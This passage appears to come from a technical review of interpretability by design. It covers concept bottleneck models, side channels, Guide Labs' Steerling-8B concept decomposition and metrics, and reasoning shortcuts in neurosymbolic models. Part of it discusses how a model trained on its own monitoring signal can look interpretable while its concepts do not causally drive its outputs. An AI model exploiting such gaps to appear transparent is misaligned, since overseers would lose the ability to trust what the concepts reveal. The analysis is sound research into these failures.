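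Espinosa Zarlenga's most direct evidence on reasons comes from comparing weights. For each species, he compared the five largest label-predictor weights in the model with 500 unnamed activations with the five largest in the baseline. On average 4.3 of the five matched, about the same as between two baselines trained from different random starts (4.5). Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, only 2.0 matched. So the model trained with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ ranks the named concepts much as the baseline does. But a linear label predictor adds up weights multiplied by activations, so many small terms can outweigh five large ones. Five concepts with weights of 2 and scores of at most 1 contribute no more than 10, while 500 activations of size 1 with weights of 0.1 can contribute 50. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the baseline was with all 22 concepts correct,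 which suggests that the unnamed part matters a great deal.

Espinosa Zarlenga answers that missing concepts leave even a model without leakage unable to explain its predictions fully, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But when the concept values do not settle the species, they still fully explain a hard model's prediction, because it depends on nothing else, though the prediction is often wrong. Parisini and colleagues accept these errors, and advise developers who cannot obtain the missing concepts to conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such models impractical, and regards claims that leakage harms interpretability as unfalsifiable until someone says what to measure. Parisini and colleagues' requirement that outputs trace to concepts suggests a test, which is to swap the 500 unnamed activations between photographs while holding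 the 22 named scores fixed, and count how often the predicted species changes.

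## Computation that goes around the concept layer

Many later concept bottleneck models have a side channel. They compute the answer as $f(\hat c, \psi(x))$, where $\hat c$ holds the concept scores and $\psi(x)$ is a second representation of the input with no named parts. Espinosa Zarlenga's 500 unnamed activations are one such representation. Researchers call a network of this kind a hybrid bottleneck. Another common side channel is a residual connection, which adds a correction to the prediction made from the concepts.

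Designers add side channels around the concept layer mainly to recover the accuracy lost when the list of concepts is incomplete, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes. In language modelling the loss would be severe, because no list of topics determines the next word. Gao and colleagues class designs with side channels as intrinsically interpretable, but say that they gain capability by letting the explanation match the computation less closely.

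With a side channel, the task loss no longer determines whether the model uses the concept layer. Suppose the side channel contains a copy $z$ of the stripe score $\hat c$, and the output is

$$y = a\hat c + (2-a)z$$

Because $z = \hat c$, every value of $a$ gives the same output. The output depends entirely on the readable score at $a=2$ and not at all at $a=0$. Retraining could move $a$ from 2 to 0 even if the developer froze the whole concept encoder. The scores would be unchanged and still accurate, but the model would no longer use them.

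One remedy is to keep the named concepts out of the side channel. Gao and colleagues describe CB-LLM, a language model with a concept bottleneck and an unnamed side channel. Its designers use adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel. If this works, no copy $z$ exists and the model has to get the concept from $\hat c$. Other information in the side channel can still dominate the output.

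Several tests measure how much a model relies on its side channel. Overwriting $\hat c$ by hand would reveal $a$ in the example above. Removing the side channel, or replacing it with its average value, shows how much performance depends on it. If the network simply adds the two paths together, their contributions to the output can be compared directly. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, also used a "probing gap", which is how much better a probe detects a concept in the concept pathway than in the residual. They worried that larger networks have more capacity to route around a bottleneck, and found that the gap stayed positive as their models grew. But like other probe results, the gap does not show which path the output uses. In the example with the copied score, the gap is zero for every value of $a$.

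### The three-way split in Steerling-8B

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports how the company built Steerling-8B and follows its concept layer through three stages of training.

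Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It generates text one block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The tokens in a block start out masked, and the model fills them in any order. For each position, 32 transformer layers produce a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, the output layer turns $h$ directly into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept module between $h$ and the output layer.

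The module contains two small networks, called heads, that read $h$. The known head gives a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1 to each of 33,732 named concepts. The unknown head gives a score $u_j$ to each of 101,196 unnamed ones. Every concept also has a learned embedding, $K_i$ or $U_j$, which is a vector of the same length as $h$. The module computes

$$\hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

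and passes the sum $\hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$ to the output layer. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two heads fail to reproduce. The output layer is linear, so the logit for token $y$, whose output weights are $W_y$, splits exactly into three parts:

$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

The named part splits further into one contribution, $k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$, for each named concept.

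The residual is defined to make the three parts always add up to $h$, so the output layer receives what it would have received without a concept module. The equation would hold even if the heads produced random numbers. Madsen and colleagues warn that if the output depends mostly on the residual, the decomposition is "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Changing a concept score affects the output only if the residual $\varepsilon$ keeps its old value, since recomputing it would cancel the change.

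The 2025 design had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through $\hat k + \hat u$. Madsen and colleagues compared versions with and without the residual in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, and kept the residual. Without it, the model predicted text worse throughout training and levelled off at about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, compared with 36% with the residual.

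Even without the residual, the unnamed concepts, which make up three quarters of the total, would be a side channel. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs interprets them after training, as people do with sparse autoencoder latents, by finding the vocabulary tokens that each concept's embedding promotes most. No label in the training data ties an unnamed concept to that interpretation.

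### What pushes information through the concepts

The three parts always add up to $h$, even if the heads are useless, so something in training has to make the heads useful. Residual dropout helps by randomly removing part of $\varepsilon$ during training so that the output layer cannot rely on it. The dropout rate was 0.1 during pretraining.

The training loss has four terms with equal weights. The main one is the error in predicting masked tokens. The concept loss compares the known head's scores with labels from Atlas, the company's annotation system, in which a separate model labels short chunks of text, typically of about 150 tokens. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with another model. A label applies to a whole chunk, so Madsen and colleagues combine the scores $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ at each masked token $t$:

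$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

The loss is the cross-entropy between this value and the label, and it constrains individual token scores only loosely. If 150 masked tokens each score 0.02, the chunk scores 0.95, although no single token's score is high enough for a reader to notice.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to supply what the labelled concepts leave out:

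$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \text{average of } \|\hat u - (h - \hat k^{\text{GT}})\|^2$$

Here $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ is the sum of the embeddings of the chunk's labeled concepts. If a chunk has no labels, the unknown head's target is $h$ itself. A perfect unknown head could therefore carry the whole computation.

The independence loss discourages the two heads from representing the same information. Let $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the vectors $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ for $n$ masked tokens, with the averages subtracted, and let $d$ be the length of each vector. Then

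$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2(n-1)}\,\|\Psi^\top \Phi\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The loss is zero when no coordinate of $\hat k$ is linearly correlated with any coordinate of $\hat u$, though the two can still be related in nonlinear ways. It also depends on the size of the vectors. Doubling all of them multiplies the loss by 16 without making them any more correlated. Like the reconstruction loss, it updates only the unknown head.

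Teacher forcing means giving the output layer the true concepts instead of the predicted ones, here to limit leakage. Koh and colleagues' independent training does this at every step, but a language model trained that way would get no training with its own predicted concepts. Madsen and colleagues therefore use $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ in place of $\hat k$ with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining. They do the same for the unknown head, replacing its output with $h - \hat k^{\text{GT}}$.

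### Four metrics

Madsen and colleagues track the layer with four numbers, including the concept loss and the independence loss on held-out text. The concept loss is hard to interpret because most of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. Steerling-8B's loss is 0.002, but if a typical chunk had ten labels, a head that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.003. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts.

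Known concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a sampled concept's name and description match the tokens its embedding favours most (those with the highest values of $K_c \cdot W_y$). It tests how the concept would affect the output, but not whether the concept's score is high on text where the concept is present.

Concept contribution is meant to measure dependence:

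$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

The concept contribution counts named and unnamed concepts together, and its absolute values hide cancellation between positive and negative terms. The made-up cases below all have the same logit and concept contribution, but the named concepts play very different roles in them.

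| Case | Named | Unnamed | Residual | Logit | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts dominate | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Unnamed concepts dominate | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Concepts cancel out | 21 | −21 | 7 | 7 | 0.86 |

None of the four metrics tests stability, because none compares the concept scores for the same text before and after a stage of training.

Alignment provides the clearest evidence about teacher forcing. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Madsen and colleagues let the probability of substituting true concepts fall to 0 instead of 0.5. Token prediction was unaffected, but alignment levelled off near 2.6 instead of rising to about 3.7. Both runs used the concept loss, so supervising the scores was not enough to make the embeddings match their names, and the true concepts also had to be used in the prediction.

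### Pretraining and entangled heads

Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens. Concept contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during the run. With all the losses on, alignment slipped to 3.73 after peaking near 4 in the first third, and the concept loss rose slightly after falling early.

The independence loss stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the final third to a peak of about 2.7, and ended at 1.907. The known and unknown heads had come to represent overlapping information, which is a version of the problem with the copied stripe score. If both heads represent the same topic, the size of a named concept's contribution depends partly on how they happen to divide that topic.

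Madsen and colleagues attribute the problem to two training schedules. By then, they were masking most of each input, which left the model little context, and using teacher forcing less often. The timing fits, but they inferred the cause by plotting the schedules against the metrics and did not test each schedule separately. Their smaller trial runs had shown no sign of the problem.

The model also responded poorly to steering, here adding a concept's embedding to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. Madsen and colleagues steered a late pretraining checkpoint towards 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model graded the text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and for quality. Steered text scored higher for presence of the concept than text from prompts that named and described it (1.07 against 0.91), but much lower for quality (0.97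 against 1.59).

For about a third of the less frequent concepts, the known head's score stayed near zero at every steering strength, even while the concept's own embedding was being added to $h$. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions during training. Steering can still change the text in these cases, because adding a vector $v$ to the final hidden state adds $v \cdot W_y$ to the logit regardless of the known head's score. The decomposition then assigns the change to the unnamed concepts or the residual. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the readable scores control the output.

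### Mid-training and the steering phases

Mid-training was a shorter run of 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code. Guide Labs also changed the training method. It returned to a uniform spread of masking levels, phased out teacher forcing, and raised residual dropout to 0.3. It limited each prediction to the 32 strongest named and 128 strongest unnamed concepts, and added an independence term between the residual and the named concepts. Because the data and method changed together, this stage doesn't isolate the effect of new data on the layer.

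The company also taught the model to respond to steering. After a 100-step warm-up, it ran four phases of 90 steps each, using about 400 million tokens with concept labels on individual tokens instead of whole chunks. At positions labelled with a concept $c$, it added that concept's embedding and trained the model on two extra losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{respond}} = -\text{average of } \log k_{c,t}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{express}} = -\text{average of } \log P_t(\mathcal{T}_c)$$

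The respond loss pushes the concept's score towards 1. The express loss raises the total probability $P_t(\mathcal{T}_c)$ of a set of words $\mathcal{T}_c$ that are unusually common in text about the concept. Neither loss penalises a high concept score in the wrong place. During these phases, Guide Labs turned off the concept, reconstruction and independence losses. The phases covered only about 1% of the tokens in mid-training, and the usual losses applied for the rest.

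To measure the effect of the steering phases, Madsen and colleagues ran a 10-billion-token version of mid-training with and without them.

| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained | prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained | steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short mid-training, no steering phases | steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
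| Short mid-training, with steering phases | steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full mid-training | steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Most of the gain in concept presence came from ordinary mid-training. The steering phases mainly improved the quality of the steered text and had little effect on general benchmarks. After full mid-training, the combined score was still slightly below the score from prompting the pretrained model. These results are averages, so they do not show whether the rare concepts that had been unresponsive began to respond.

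Over full mid-training, concept contribution rose from 0.851 to 0.876, alignment rose from 3.73 to 3.77, and the independence loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546. The rise in contribution is expected given the stronger residual dropout. The small rise in alignment is harder to interpret. The express loss trains the model to produce a concept's characteristic words when its embedding is present, which is close to what alignment measures, although Madsen and colleagues present alignment as a property that no loss directly supervises.

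The independence loss is also very sensitive to the training set-up. In the company's smaller models, it fell by a factor of 3 to 10 during a final phase that lowered the learning rate and phased out teacher forcing for the named concepts, while the other metrics barely changed. Extrapolating from those models to Steerling-8B also gave inconsistent results, with a predicted independence loss of 2.16 from a fit based on total computation and 0.62 from a fit based on model size and data.

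### Instruction tuning under continued supervision

Guide Labs then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions on a public collection of dialogues. Madsen and colleagues conclude that this fine-tuning preserved the model's interpretability.

| Metric | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
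| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The independence loss rose by 85%, to above its pretraining peak. Madsen and colleagues call this change a decrease in their text, but they interpret it as more overlap between known and unknown concepts, which matches the rise in the table. They have no firm explanation, but suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in dialogue, where the user's text and the assistant's reply can concern different things. Larger vectors could also have raised the loss even if the correlation was no stronger. So the improvement in separation from mid-training did not last, or at least this metric doesn't show that it did.

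The other results are evidence about retraining with continued concept supervision. Guide Labs annotated the whole dialogue collection with the same labelling model it had used for pretraining. It kept the concept, reconstruction and independence losses, applying them to the assistant's final reply in each example. It did not freeze the concept module, but the peak learning rate was one sixteenth of the pretraining rate, which limits how far the weights are likely to move. Under these conditions, the named embeddings still favoured suitable words. This result may not hold if a developer fine-tunes the model without concept labels.

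Madsen and colleagues report no run that tests that position. Their seven pretraining ablations vary the block size, the masking schedule, the number and storage of unnamed concepts, the residual, and the two teacher-forcing schedules, but all keep the interpretability losses. Their comparison models without those losses have no concept module. It is therefore unclear how much the losses contributed during instruction tuning, or whether the layer would have kept its meaning without them.

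Concept names may be easier to keep than to establish. Removing teacher forcing early in training kept alignment low in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but Steerling-8B's alignment did not fall when Guide Labs phased out teacher forcing after 1.2 trillion tokens. The models differed in size, data and learning rate, and the concept loss was on in both, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Guide Labs designed these metrics, trained the model and took the measurements. Its headline claim in the release announcement is that over 84% of token-level contribution comes from the concept module, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts.

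### Do the named concepts drive the output?

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that a model trained to match concept labels could look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post compares this with "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to monitor it. Such training risks improving the signal without changing the behaviour it was supposed to reveal.

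The exact decomposition answers part of this objection. If "legal language" contributes 3 to the logit for "plaintiff", then removing that contribution while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit by 3. A named concept with a large contribution is therefore part of the final sum. But the heads are applied to $h$ only after all 32 transformer layers have run, and the output layer receives all of $h$ regardless of the heads' scores. Different heads could divide the same $h$ into different concepts without changing any output. The decomposition therefore explains the last linear step, but little of how the model computed $h$.

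Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers specific questions about attribution, not every part of the network. They also note that leakage could make a concept's name misleading even when its calculated contribution is correct. For example, a concept named "sports" could encode gender.

Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that $\hat k + \hat u$ contains most of what those tasks require. This result is stronger evidence of dependence than concept contribution, because large terms that cancel out could not produce it. However, the unnamed concepts stayed in place, and removing them as well would show how much the named concepts can do alone.

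Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), who work outside the company, tested the named concepts in *Interpretability without actionability* by overwriting their scores. They asked Steerling-8B to identify medical emergencies in 132 cases written by a physician. The model caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, they selected the 20 concepts whose scores differed most between caught and missed emergencies, and tried new values for those scores. The best value was zero, which corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Setting randomly chosen concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong. The difference between the selected and random concepts was not statistically significant ($p = 0.84$).

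Basu and colleagues conclude that the concept layer contributes very little to the model's computation, partly because 99.92% of the scores were below 0.01. This is weak evidence, because the model is designed to use only 32 of its 33,732 concepts at a time, and the remaining 0.08% of scores corresponds to about 27 concepts. The selected concepts' scores differed by only 0.002 on average between caught and missed cases, so these concepts may have had little to do with emergencies. The researchers chose them by score, not by name, and describe the library as medical, though it covers general web text, code and mathematics.

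Chance may explain most of the changed answers. Basu and colleagues generated the baseline answers by random sampling. If steering had only produced a new answer with the same 36% chance of catching an emergency, it would have corrected about 36% of the misses and spoiled about 64% of the correct answers. The run with random concepts corrected 31% and spoiled 62%. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that these concepts controlled the answer, but it was poorly suited to detecting the effect of a well-chosen one, such as a concept for severe allergic reactions.

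## Fixed rules satisfied by concepts with the wrong meaning

One way to stop a model from bypassing its concepts or learning to exploit leakage is to use a label predictor that isn't trained. Neurosymbolic models do this by combining a neural concept encoder with a fixed logical rule that predicts the label. The rule's inputs have names such as "pedestrian" and "red light". Developers usually train these models on the labels alone, so the encoder only has to produce values that make the rule give the right label. It may not use the names as intended, although people who write such rules tend to assume it will.

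*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. An encoder that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, and red lights for pedestrians, still produces the right action on every image. This is a reasoning shortcut, a set of concepts that satisfies the rule on all the training data but does not mean what the designers intended. More data of the same kind would not expose it, because the right and wrong encoders would still produce the same actions. A new rule might expose it, such as one that lets ambulances cross red lights in an emergency. An ambulance with this encoder would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

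To state this exactly, let $c$ be the true concept values for an input, $m(c)$ the values that the encoder reports, and $f$ the rule. The mapping $m$ is a shortcut if

$$f(m(c)) = f(c) \ \text{ for every } c \text{ in the training data, but } m(c) \neq c \text{ for some } c$$

### Counting the mappings for XOR

The rule $y = a \text{ XOR } b$ gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. If the network processes both inputs together, it can map each of the four cases to any of the four pairs of values, so there are $4^4 = 256$ deterministic mappings. To get every answer right, it must map $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ to pairs whose XOR is 0, and $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ to pairs whose XOR is 1. Each case has two such pairs, so $2^4 = 16$ mappings work. One is the intended mapping, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

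| True $(a,b)$ | Answer | Intended | Both inverted | Answer stored in $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the last column, the first concept is always 0 and the second is the answer. The encoder computes the answer itself, and the rule only passes it on. The output still depends entirely on the readable concepts, so this model would pass a test that checks only for that dependence. A refitted readout could not recover the true bits, because different cases now have the same concept values. Twelve of the 16 mappings merge cases in this way, and the other four keep them distinct.

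If the network reads each bit from its own image, each reading has to change whenever its bit does, because changing one bit always changes the answer. Each reading is therefore either correct or inverted. Inverting only one would make every answer wrong, so the only possible mappings are the intended one and the one that inverts both concepts.

Nothing in the training data favours the correct reading of the digits over the swapped one. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained such a model 20 times on pairs of handwritten zeros and ones. All 20 runs learned to answer correctly, but 11 read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Correcting only one digit in a swapped reading makes the model's answer wrong. Given $(1,0)$, a model that swaps the digits reads $(0,1)$ and correctly answers 1. If a user corrects the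 first digit, the reading becomes $(1,1)$ and the answer changes to 0.

When the data cannot distinguish between several mappings, *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) recommends that a model spread its probability evenly over them. Most neurosymbolic models cannot do this for XOR, because they treat the concepts as independent given the input. If each bit has a probability of 0.5, each of the four pairs has a probability of 0.25, and the model gives the wrong answer half the time. To avoid this, van Krieken and colleagues used a network with one output for each pair and trained it towards equal probabilities for all pairs consistent with the answer. When the digits differed, it gave a probability of 0.5 to each of $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. These equal probabilities show the user that the readings are arbitrary, but they do not restore the intended meaning.

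A developer can get a similar warning by training several ordinary models and comparing their concepts. If two models get every answer right but their concepts differ, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching concepts don't rule out a shortcut, since all the models could have learned the same one.

### More concepts and missing data

If $M$ combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, a network that sees all the inputs together can map them to one another in $M^M$ ways without changing the answer. With the XOR of three bits, four combinations lead to each answer, so there are $4^4 \cdot 4^4 = 65{,}536$ possible mappings. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) added a reconstruction loss, which trains a second network to rebuild the original bits from the concepts. This rules out mappings that merge different combinations, leaving $4! \cdot 4! = 576$, but the trained model still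 learned a shortcut.

Reading the bits separately helps much more. According to *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), only the intended mapping remains if the same network reads each of the three bits. That network must invert all the bits or none, and inverting all three changes their XOR.

The count also depends on which cases are in the training data. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes a tool that estimates the count before training. For three-bit XOR, it gave 24 when the data contained all eight cases and 192 when the data contained only one. These figures fit an encoder that reads each concept from a single bit, but may take the bits in any order and treat each one differently. With all eight cases, the bits can be taken in six orders and an even number of them inverted in four ways, which gives 24 mappings,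 including the intended one. Retraining often changes the data. In *LTLZinc* (2025), a benchmark for neurosymbolic models that learn over time, a simple change in how the training examples were sampled made shortcuts far more likely.

### Learning a sequence of tasks

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, were the first to study reasoning shortcuts in models that learn one task after another. They mainly used DeepProbLog, a neurosymbolic system in which a network gives a probability for each value of each concept. To find the probability of an answer, DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it:

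$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,f(c)=y}\ \prod_j p(c_j\mid x)$$

Training maximises this probability for the correct answers. They proved that the encoder reaches the maximum if and only if, for every training example, it gives all its probability to combinations that produce the correct answer, no matter how it divides the probability among them. An encoder that starts with the right concepts can therefore switch to wrong ones during retraining without increasing the loss.

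A fixed rule does have a clear benefit, because the model cannot forget it. One experiment tested this on a sequence of nine tasks in which the model adds two handwritten digits. Each task covers only two of the possible sums, and the sequence was designed to have no shortcuts. The experiment compared DeepProbLog, which is given the rule for addition, with a concept bottleneck model, whose label predictor has to learn it. Both used dark experience replay (DER), which stores some old examples with the old model's outputs and mixes them into later training. After the last task, DeepProbLog got 68.3% of answers right across all nine tasks, without any concept labels. The bottleneck model got 18.6%, although it had concept labels for 10% of the examples. Its concept accuracy was 53.1%, so much of the lost accuracy came from the label predictor.

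Shortcuts appear in the CLE4EVR dataset, which contains computer-generated pictures of two objects. The rule compares the objects, and the answer is "same colour", "same shape", "both" or "neither". Each of five tasks introduces two new colours and two new shapes, for a total of ten colours and ten shapes.

Suppose the model learns to recognise grey and red in the first task, and the second task contains only green and blue objects. The second task's answers require only that green and blue get different names, and replaying the first task's pictures with their answers requires only that grey and red get different names. Two names are therefore enough for all four colours, and the encoder can start calling grey objects "green" and red objects "blue" without getting any answers wrong on either task.

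DeepProbLog did lose its concepts in this way. With DER and concept labels for 10% of the examples in each task, it finished with 75.1% of answers right across the five tasks, but only 19.2% of concepts. A model trained from scratch on each task, which retains nothing from earlier ones, got 39.2% of answers and 17.9% of concepts right. Replay therefore preserved many of the old answers but almost none of the old concepts. A model that classified colours and shapes correctly only for the last of the five tasks would be expected to have a concept accuracy of about one fifth.

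The damage showed on pictures that combined objects from different tasks, where the model got only 26.1% right even though the answer was always "neither". If it uses the same name for red and pink, for example, it will conclude that a red object and a pink object have the same colour.

Their third dataset shows the same problem with arithmetic. The first task has only four kinds of sum: 0+6, 4+6, 2+8 and 4+8. If the network reads a 4 as $t$, the four answers determine how it must read the other digits:

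$$6 \to 10-t, \qquad 0 \to t-4, \qquad 8 \to 12-t, \qquad 2 \to t-2$$

Let $t$ be the digit that the model reads when shown a 4. Every $t$ from 4 to 9 gives valid digits, so there are six solutions, but only $t=4$ is right. The second task uses every combination of odd digits. After training on both tasks, models with replay often settled on $t=9$, probably because a handwritten 4 looks like a 9. These models read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3. With 10% concept labels, the replay method DER got 77.5% of answers right on the two tasks but only 6.8% on new sums, such as an even digit plus an odd one.

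### Concept rehearsal

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues designed a method called COOL to preserve the concepts as well as the answers. It begins by teaching the encoder the right concepts, using a few examples in each task that have concept labels. It also saves a random sample of training examples in a small memory. For each one, it stores the input $x$, the answer $y$ and the old encoder's probabilities for every concept, $\tilde q$. While the model learns the next task, COOL draws examples from this memory and adds a penalty to the loss:

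$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{COOL}} = \text{average of } \Big[\lambda_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(C\mid x)\,\|\,\tilde q\big) - \lambda_y \log p(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The left-hand term is concept rehearsal. Its KL divergence is zero when the new encoder gives the same concept probabilities as the old one, and grows as the probabilities diverge. The right-hand term is ordinary replay of the answers, and the two $\lambda$ coefficients weight the terms. In CLE4EVR, calling a grey object "green" would raise the concept term but leave the answer term unchanged. COOL is a form of pinning that penalises changes in the readings while allowing the weights to change.

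A second theorem explains why this should help with the answers too. Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the new model's loss on the current task, the $t$-th in the sequence, and $L_{\text{old}}$ the old model's average loss on the earlier tasks. The new model's average loss on all $t$ tasks is at most

$$\frac{1}{t}L_{\text{new}} + \frac{t-1}{t}\Big[L_{\text{old}} + \gamma \sum_{x} \big\|p(C\mid x) - p_{\text{old}}(C\mid x)\big\|_1\Big]$$

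The sum covers all the old examples, and $\gamma$ is a constant. If the old model did well and the concept probabilities have barely changed, the new model must also do well on the old tasks, even if each task has a different rule. But $\gamma$ can be large when either model gives some correct answer a very low probability, and COOL controls the change only on the examples it stores.

On CLE4EVR, COOL stored 250 examples and used almost exactly as much memory as DER.

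| Examples with concept labels | Method | Answers right | Concepts right | New combinations right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DER | 77.7% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| none | COOL | 70.7% | 8.5% | 25.6% |
| 1% per task | DER | 73.3% | 19.1% | 24.9% |
| 1% per task | COOL | 83.2% | 85.9% | 91.1% |
| 10% per task | DER | 75.1% | 19.2% | 26.1% |
| 10% per task | COOL | 85.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

Going from no labels to 1% matters far more than going from 1% to 10%, although 1% is only about 12 examples per task. Without labels, COOL did no better than DER on concepts, because it preserves the old encoder's outputs whether or not they are correct. Labels for the first task alone would not have been enough, since each task introduces new colours and shapes that need labels too.

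On the arithmetic tasks with shortcuts, recovery was only partial. With 10% concept labels, COOL raised concept accuracy from 49.5% to 80.2% and accuracy on new sums from 6.8% to 57.1%. Its accuracy on the two training tasks was lower than DER's (70.7% against 77.5%).

The labels also have to be correct, or rehearsal will preserve their mistakes. Debole and colleagues found that labels from vision-language models can differ considerably from manual annotations, even when experts write the concept descriptions.

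### When answers and rules determine the concepts

Researchers call concepts identifiable when the rule and the training answers allow only one mapping, which would make concept labels unnecessary. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues bring together the main results. If the true concepts determine the answer, but several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, an unrestricted encoder can learn a shortcut even from infinite data. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, every encoder that fits the answers perfectly has the right concepts. This also requires that a model can't become more confident in an answer by splitting its probability between combinations that lead to different answers, a condition DeepProbLog meets.

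Wang and colleagues (2023) give a simpler test for a shared network that reads each input separately. A rule passes if using the same concept for every input gives a different answer for each concept. Addition passes because 0+0 and 1+1 have different answers, while XOR fails because both pairs give 0. When a rule with $k$ inputs passes, the concept error is at most on the order of the answer error to the power $1/k$. With two digits, this is the square root, so a small answer error still allows a much larger concept error. The test also requires that repeated digits can occur in the data. The arithmetic task with six solutions uses addition but has no repeated digits. Adding the example 4+4=8 would have left only the intended solution.

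Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the question as a puzzle of assigning a label to each network output. In their example, four outputs take the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The first and last labels must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Requiring the second output to be 1 leaves two of them. (The paper gives four, which would be correct if outputs could share a label.) Also requiring the first output to be 0 leaves only the intended assignment.

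If the rules still hold after two labels are swapped, they allow a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues proved that testing for such swaps is necessary but not sufficient, because three or more labels can also rotate. Suppose three outputs need the labels 0, 1 and 2, and each output must be one more than the previous one, counting 0 as one more than 2. The assignments (0,1,2), (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) all work, but no single swap turns one into another. Their program therefore searches for every alternative assignment, then adds constraints until only the intended one is left. Deciding whether any shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of rules.

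Some added constraints remove far more shortcuts than others. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describe a small task with two training examples: an image of 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and an image of 3 and 2 with the answer 5. If one network reads each digit separately, the possible readings are easy to count.

| What the training requires | Possible readings of the four digits |
|---|---|
| Correct sums | 60 |
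| Correct sums, and a different reading for each digit | 36 |
| Correct sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Correct sums and products | 4 |
| Correct sums and products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| Correct sums, and concept labels for 4 and 3 | 1 |
| Correct sums, including 4+4=8 and 3+3=6 | 1 |

The second row shows what a reconstruction loss would ideally achieve. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues recommend training on sums and products together, and write that this leaves only the intended reading. But a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 also gets both answers right, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits. A question about which digit is larger determines the order.

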